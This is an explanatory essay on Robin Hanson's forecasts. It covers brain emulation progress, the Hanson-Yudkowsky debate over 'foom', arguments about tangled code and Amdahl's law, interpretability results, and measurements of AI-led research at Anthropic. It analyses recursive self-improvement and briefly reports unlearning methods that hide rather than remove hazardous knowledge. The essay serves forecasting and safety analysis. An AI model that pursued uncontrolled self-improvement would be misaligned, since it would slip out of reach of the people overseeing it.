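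On Slate Star Codex, Alexander objects that Hanson set aside formal surveys, in which AI researchers gave much earlier dates, and had no comparable estimates from neuroscientists about emulation. He adds that people built aircraft before they could build a mechanical bird. In Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016), McCluskey criticized the calculation itself, arguing that averaging across subfields makes sense only if AI needs progress in all of them, and that one successful method might make the others obsolete. He gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about when AI other than emulations would arrive. Since then, one family of methods, trained neural networks, has taken over work from many separate subfields, which supports McCluskey's criticism.

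Hanson's published odds are on whether *The Age of Em* will prove a useful guide, which is a different question. Hanson quotes the book as giving at least 30% if its main assumptions hold and at least 5% overall, but Alexander's 2016 review quotes the overall figure as 10%. A revised edition came out in 2018, which may explain the difference. In his July 2019 post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson raised the overall figure to 80% and offered to bet at even odds.

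The proposed bet starts when ems become as cheap as the median human worker. Hanson predicts that within some number of economic doublings after that, there will be a period when ems earn more than some share of world income and the book is a useful guide. He left both numbers open, though he said the book would still be relevant if ems earned only 10%. These terms don't require ems to come first. He even expects ems to take back many jobs that people had recently lost to computers, so he assumes that other software will already have advanced a long way.

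The bet requires ems to be competitive when they arrive. They might not be if other software did nearly every job better for the same hardware cost. Hanson is confident this won't happen because of the January 2019 account of brain code and because he doubts that one team will suddenly invent general AI. His 80% estimate also requires cheap ems to arrive at some point. If he gave that a 90% chance, he would need to be about 89% sure that the book would be useful once they arrived, since 0.9 × 0.89 is about 0.8.

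Hanson later guessed that ems were slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first. Unlike the bet, that guess is about which arrives first, and current evidence bears directly on it.

### How far emulation has come

*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reviews the state of the field after a year of research and discussions with more than 50 researchers. The largest brain with a complete wiring map is a fruit fly's.

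| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | Complete since 1986 | Whole-brain models, none of them accurate |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete | One feeding response and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Small pieces | Parts, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | None | All neurons, with guessed wiring |

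The fly model, which a group at Berkeley published in 2024, uses the animal's actual wiring. The researchers sent simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, and the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But they silenced most of the model brain so it wouldn't interfere, and the model doesn't fly, learn or court.

The human simulation, also from 2024, shows that computing power alone can leave researchers far from copying a brain. A team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of normal speed. The team had no map of the connections and estimated them from an MRI scan, which can't show individual cells. It also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

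Researchers have not yet emulated even the worm's nervous system, although a computer chip from the 1980s could have run enough simple neurons for it. Schons attributes this mainly to missing data. The wiring map shows which neurons connect, but modellers also need to know how strongly and how quickly each one responds. The best recordings cover only half of the worm's neurons at once, for a few minutes, while the animal is held still. Schons expects that recording every neuron in a mammal will remain out of reach for now, so modellers will have to infer activity from the structure of dead tissue. He calls this approach speculative, and Hanson's plan to scan frozen brains requires it.

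Brain mapping is becoming much cheaper. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading alone. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million might be enough. Researchers can swell brain tissue until ordinary microscopes show its connections, and an AI tool from Google cuts proofreading by a factor of about 80. Schons estimates that a first human wiring map would cost around $100 billion at current equipment costs. He 'also estimates that a first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s, so he must be assuming that mapping costs will keep falling. That estimate also depends on success with a much smaller brain first, and he says the date could slip by another 20 to 50 years.

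Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, which would produce a generic brain without any one person's memories or personality. Such an emulation would probably not be an em in Hanson's sense, because the economy he describes depends on copying specific people who already know how to do their jobs. A generic brain would need an education first, and nobody has yet shown that an emulation can learn as a child does.

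No emulation does paid work today, while trained networks hold conversations and write a large amount of the world's new software. Ems therefore look very unlikely to reach human level first, and other AI has already advanced further than the book expected it to before ems arrived. Hanson's view that ems are easier to predict than language models is a good reason to write a book about them, but it isn't evidence about which will arrive first. His 2019 bet remains open because nobody has made a cheap em. If Schons's central dates are right, trained networks will have about two more decades to improve before they have to compete with a human emulation for work.

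## Does tangled code limit how fast AI can improve itself?

Hanson began arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky about sudden AI progress ten years before he wrote the post on brain code. Yudkowsky was an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which at the time hoped to build a self-improving AI. The two argued in blog posts on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. The institute published the exchange as a book in 2013.

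Yudkowsky predicted that AI would "foom", or improve itself very rapidly. He thought that roughly ten insights, perhaps only one or two big ones, separated the AI of the time from a superhuman mind. An AI that found them could use its new intelligence to find more, so a single project might leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or hours. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would make the economy grow much faster, but he expected everyone to speed up together because he thought useful tools need thousands of small insights from many builders, who copy one another and trade.

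Hanson does not take a side in this dispute in the 2019 post, which supports his position only indirectly. If the most general mind known is a tangled package that is hard to modify, an AI with a similar structure might also have trouble modifying itself. His more direct argument is about the number of parts in a mind.

### The argument from many parts

Hanson made this argument to staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which published its notes as *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016). The staff thought a few more advances as important as deep learning might be enough for human-level AI. Hanson disagreed, mainly because the brain seems to have many modules with different structures, and a single mental task may use many of them. The more modules a mind has, the less it helps to improve any one of them. He compared this with Google, whose software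 gave it a great advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the whole world economy.

A simple calculation, which isn't Hanson's, shows the size of the effect. Suppose a mind completes a task by using *n* parts one after another, and each takes the same time. If an engineer doubles the speed of *k* of them, the whole mind becomes

1/(1 − *k*/2*n*)

times as fast. Doubling the speed of one part in 4 makes the whole 14% faster. With one part in 100, the gain is only 0.5%, and even if that part took no time at all, the gain would be about 1%. Doubling the speed of all the parts at once makes the whole 100% faster. Yudkowsky's forecast needs something like this last case, in which one discovery improves nearly every part of the mind, including the parts that will make the next discovery.

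Hanson's "many modules" of 2016 are compatible with his 2019 claim that brains are less modular than software, because a module in the 2016 notes is a part with its own structure and job, while modularity in the 2019 post is how easily one part can be changed without changing others. A mechanical watch has many different parts, yet a watchmaker can hardly resize one gear without resizing its neighbours. If brains are like this, each improvement takes a lot of work and helps little. For example, in a mind with 100 parts where one change takes 10 alterations, all that work might bring a gain of 0.5%.

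The 2019 post also weakens the 2016 argument, although Hanson doesn't discuss this. If brain code is as abstract as he says in that post, many tasks share the same parts. If one shared part took half the time in every task, doubling its speed would make the whole mind 33% faster. His case against foom therefore depends on how many distinct parts the code still has, and he has no count of them.

### One method, many abilities

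In the same conversation, Open Philanthropy's staff suggested a way around the argument. They thought a very capable AI might be complicated, but a small set of learning methods could produce that complexity. Engineers would then improve the learning methods, which would in turn improve the AI's parts.

AI has since developed largely in this way. Most leading language models use the same type of neural network, the transformer, and developers have trained ever larger versions with more computing power. Successive models improved at translation, programming and mathematics together, although nobody built a separate part for each.

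Changes in the training method have had broad effects too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks an index that combines many benchmarks. From April 2024, the best score rose almost twice as fast as it had over the previous two years. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The timing doesn't prove the cause, and a combined score can rise even if some abilities lag behind. Still, the speedup looks much more like the result of improving all the parts at once than of improving one part in 100.

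This is a serious problem for the argument from many parts, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's forecast was right. He had expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as intelligent as a human. In practice, the broad improvements needed enormous amounts of hardware, which an AI in somebody's basement can't acquire overnight. Hanson had said in the debate that AI advances when hardware becomes cheap enough for researchers to use old methods on a larger scale.

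### Whose predictions were better?

Yudkowsky thinks later AI systems have supported his side of the debate. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and he took this as evidence that a need for accumulated human knowledge wouldn't hold AI back. Hanson replied that it was very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly. In a later discussion with the researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that the language model GPT-3 had a simpler design and broader abilities than even he had argued for, and that Hanson's view didn't allow for such a system.

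A blogger who reread the collected debate in 2023 was less sure. Yudkowsky remembered arguing that humans design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", but the blogger searched the book and couldn't find this argument. The blogger then scored the predictions that events had tested by asking whether a believer in Hanson's view or in Yudkowsky's would have been less surprised.

| Question | Better prediction |
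|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky |
| Would other AI arrive before ems? | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson |
| Would improvements to one system help others? | Hanson |
| Would computing power matter as much as algorithms? | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge that humans had accumulated? | Unclear |
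| Would a few insights be enough? | Unclear |

The blogger concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall. Commenters disagreed about several of the scores. One gave Yudkowsky the question about sharing, because developers mostly train new systems from scratch and reuse very little. Others pointed out that researchers can combine two networks by averaging their weights, though this usually works only if the networks shared their early training. Another commenter thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning couldn't work at all, since he had expected each skill to need its own engineering. On computing power, a commenter argued that a paper describing the transformer would have helped researchers in 2008 more than a shipment of modern chips.

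A later reviewer was harsher, suggesting that a prediction may never have been a real one if people still can't agree how it turned out. That seems right about the number of insights, since nobody has said what counts as an insight. The scores on sharing are more useful, because foom requires a lead that rivals can't easily copy. Researchers do copy one another's methods, though they can rarely transfer knowledge directly from one network's weights to another's.

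### Decay and fresh starts

Hanson's 2018 post on decay raises a different difficulty for self-improvement. If an AI decays as other complex systems do, each improvement might make the next one harder. Hanson counts machine learning systems among those that decay, since a system trained in one domain is usually harder to train in a very different one.

Hanson's one clear exception is generalist species, which he thinks have stayed adaptable only through a large and continuing use of resources. He reasons that if an efficient way to prevent rot had evolved, individual animals would probably have it and wouldn't age.

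The exception suggests how AI might avoid the problem. Individual animals age, but each new one grows from a fresh copy of the genes, so a species can survive the aging of its members. Similarly, AI developers can train a new network without the old weights, while keeping the training code, the data and what they learned from earlier experiments. The training code may rot, as other software does, but the tangles in the old network don't pass to the new one.

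### Editing a network or training its successor

In Yudkowsky's early descriptions of self-improvement, an AI worked directly on itself. In 2008 he described giving an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms" (quoted in Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement*, 2026). People now often use "self-improvement" for something less direct. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison defines it as what happens "when AI systems help train their successors" (Willison, 2026).

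Tangled code is a much greater obstacle to the direct method, in which an AI edits its own weights, than to training a successor. To edit its weights, an AI would have to find the ones responsible for some ability and change them without damaging its other abilities. An AI that helps to train a successor doesn't need to understand the old network. It can improve the training program, select data and test new designs, and training will then set every weight. Hanson's 2019 post describes a close parallel in ordinary software, where programmers who change a program recompile it instead of editing the old output. A network's weights are also a kind of output, and the training code and data are their source.

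Recompiling a program is usually quick, though, while training a leading model takes a great deal of time and hardware. Tangled code can therefore slow self-improvement by ruling out the faster method. For example, a laboratory might need 12 months to produce a generation of AI, with 9 months of research that AI can speed up and 3 months of training that it can't. If each generation doubles the speed of research, the next three take 7.5, 5.25 and about 4.1 months, and the time never falls below 3. If each generation doubled the speed of training too, they would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them would fit into two years.

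The fixed training time rules out improvement within hours, but new generations could still arrive up to four times as often as before. Better methods might also shorten the training. Hanson's point about tangled code is therefore a better argument against the most extreme version of foom than against very fast progress.

### How tangled are trained networks?

An AI could take the faster route if it could read a network well enough to edit it. Many researchers have thought this hopeless, partly because neurons in trained networks seemed to mix unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

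Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread such cases. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* examines the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied. He credits better tools and newer models for the difference, and warns that the exact figures depend on what counts as a single job.

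Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In one test, switching off all but the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the active parts of a model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same standard to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, or piece of text, but a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so there are far more neurons to follow when tracing a single prediction.

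Cammarata's critics doubt that neurons with clear functions make the whole network understandable. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, thinks people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

Whether people can change one thing in a model without changing others matters more to Hanson's argument than whether they can read a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some evidence on this from work at Anthropic. It builds on a companion study, which found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once but that knowledge of a fact depends on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap could steer a model's behaviour using individual neurons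 about as well as with existing methods that require extra training.

Removing knowledge was harder. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had altered to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the information instead of removing it. Deleting one body of knowledge should be much easier than making a whole network more intelligent, so these results suggest that networks can be fairly easy to read but hard to redesign.

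### AI research by AI

Laboratories' models already help train the next ones, so the laboratories don't have to wait for anyone to solve this problem. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much of the work AI does. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise.

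The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from internal records into categories. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part in it. AI was at least an active collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Because the company's own model produced the ratings, the size of the change since February is probably more informative than the exact share.

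The share of work that AI leads doesn't directly show how much faster research goes. If the work Claude led took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would take 74% as long, which makes it only about 35% faster. A larger gain would require AI to speed up much of the remaining work too. Hanson's argument from many parts applies to the research process, whatever the structure of the minds that do the research.

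Lambert uses the same arithmetic, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, to argue that self-improvement will be "lossy". A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and he expects AI systems to have the same problem when they direct other agents. Similar agents also tend to propose similar solutions. He adds that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together, and that people will still decide who gets expensive hardware. Lambert therefore expects progress to be closer to linear than explosive, although he thought 2026 would feel like a huge step.

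Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take self-improvement seriously but think most tests of it are too narrow. They say AI has improved rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers, and that the gap between these and open-ended tasks is growing. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People at the company still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

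The best measurement so far suggests that these bottlenecks haven't prevented a large acceleration. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

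Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, still concludes that Anthropic has passed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

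Whether AI self-improvement compounds depends on how much of research AI can speed up. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic thought that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers' labour about 5 times as fast would be enough. By Amdahl's law, a fivefold gain doubles overall progress if it applies to 62.5% of the work, and a fortyfold gain does so at 51%. A fairly small disagreement about the share of work that AI can accelerate is therefore enough to produce very different forecasts.

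A single doubling fits both Lambert's view and Cotra's extrapolation. Epoch AI found an acceleration of similar size in 2024, when AI led very little AI research, and it didn't set off a series of further doublings. The later doubling might, because this time the faster progress also improves the systems that do the research.
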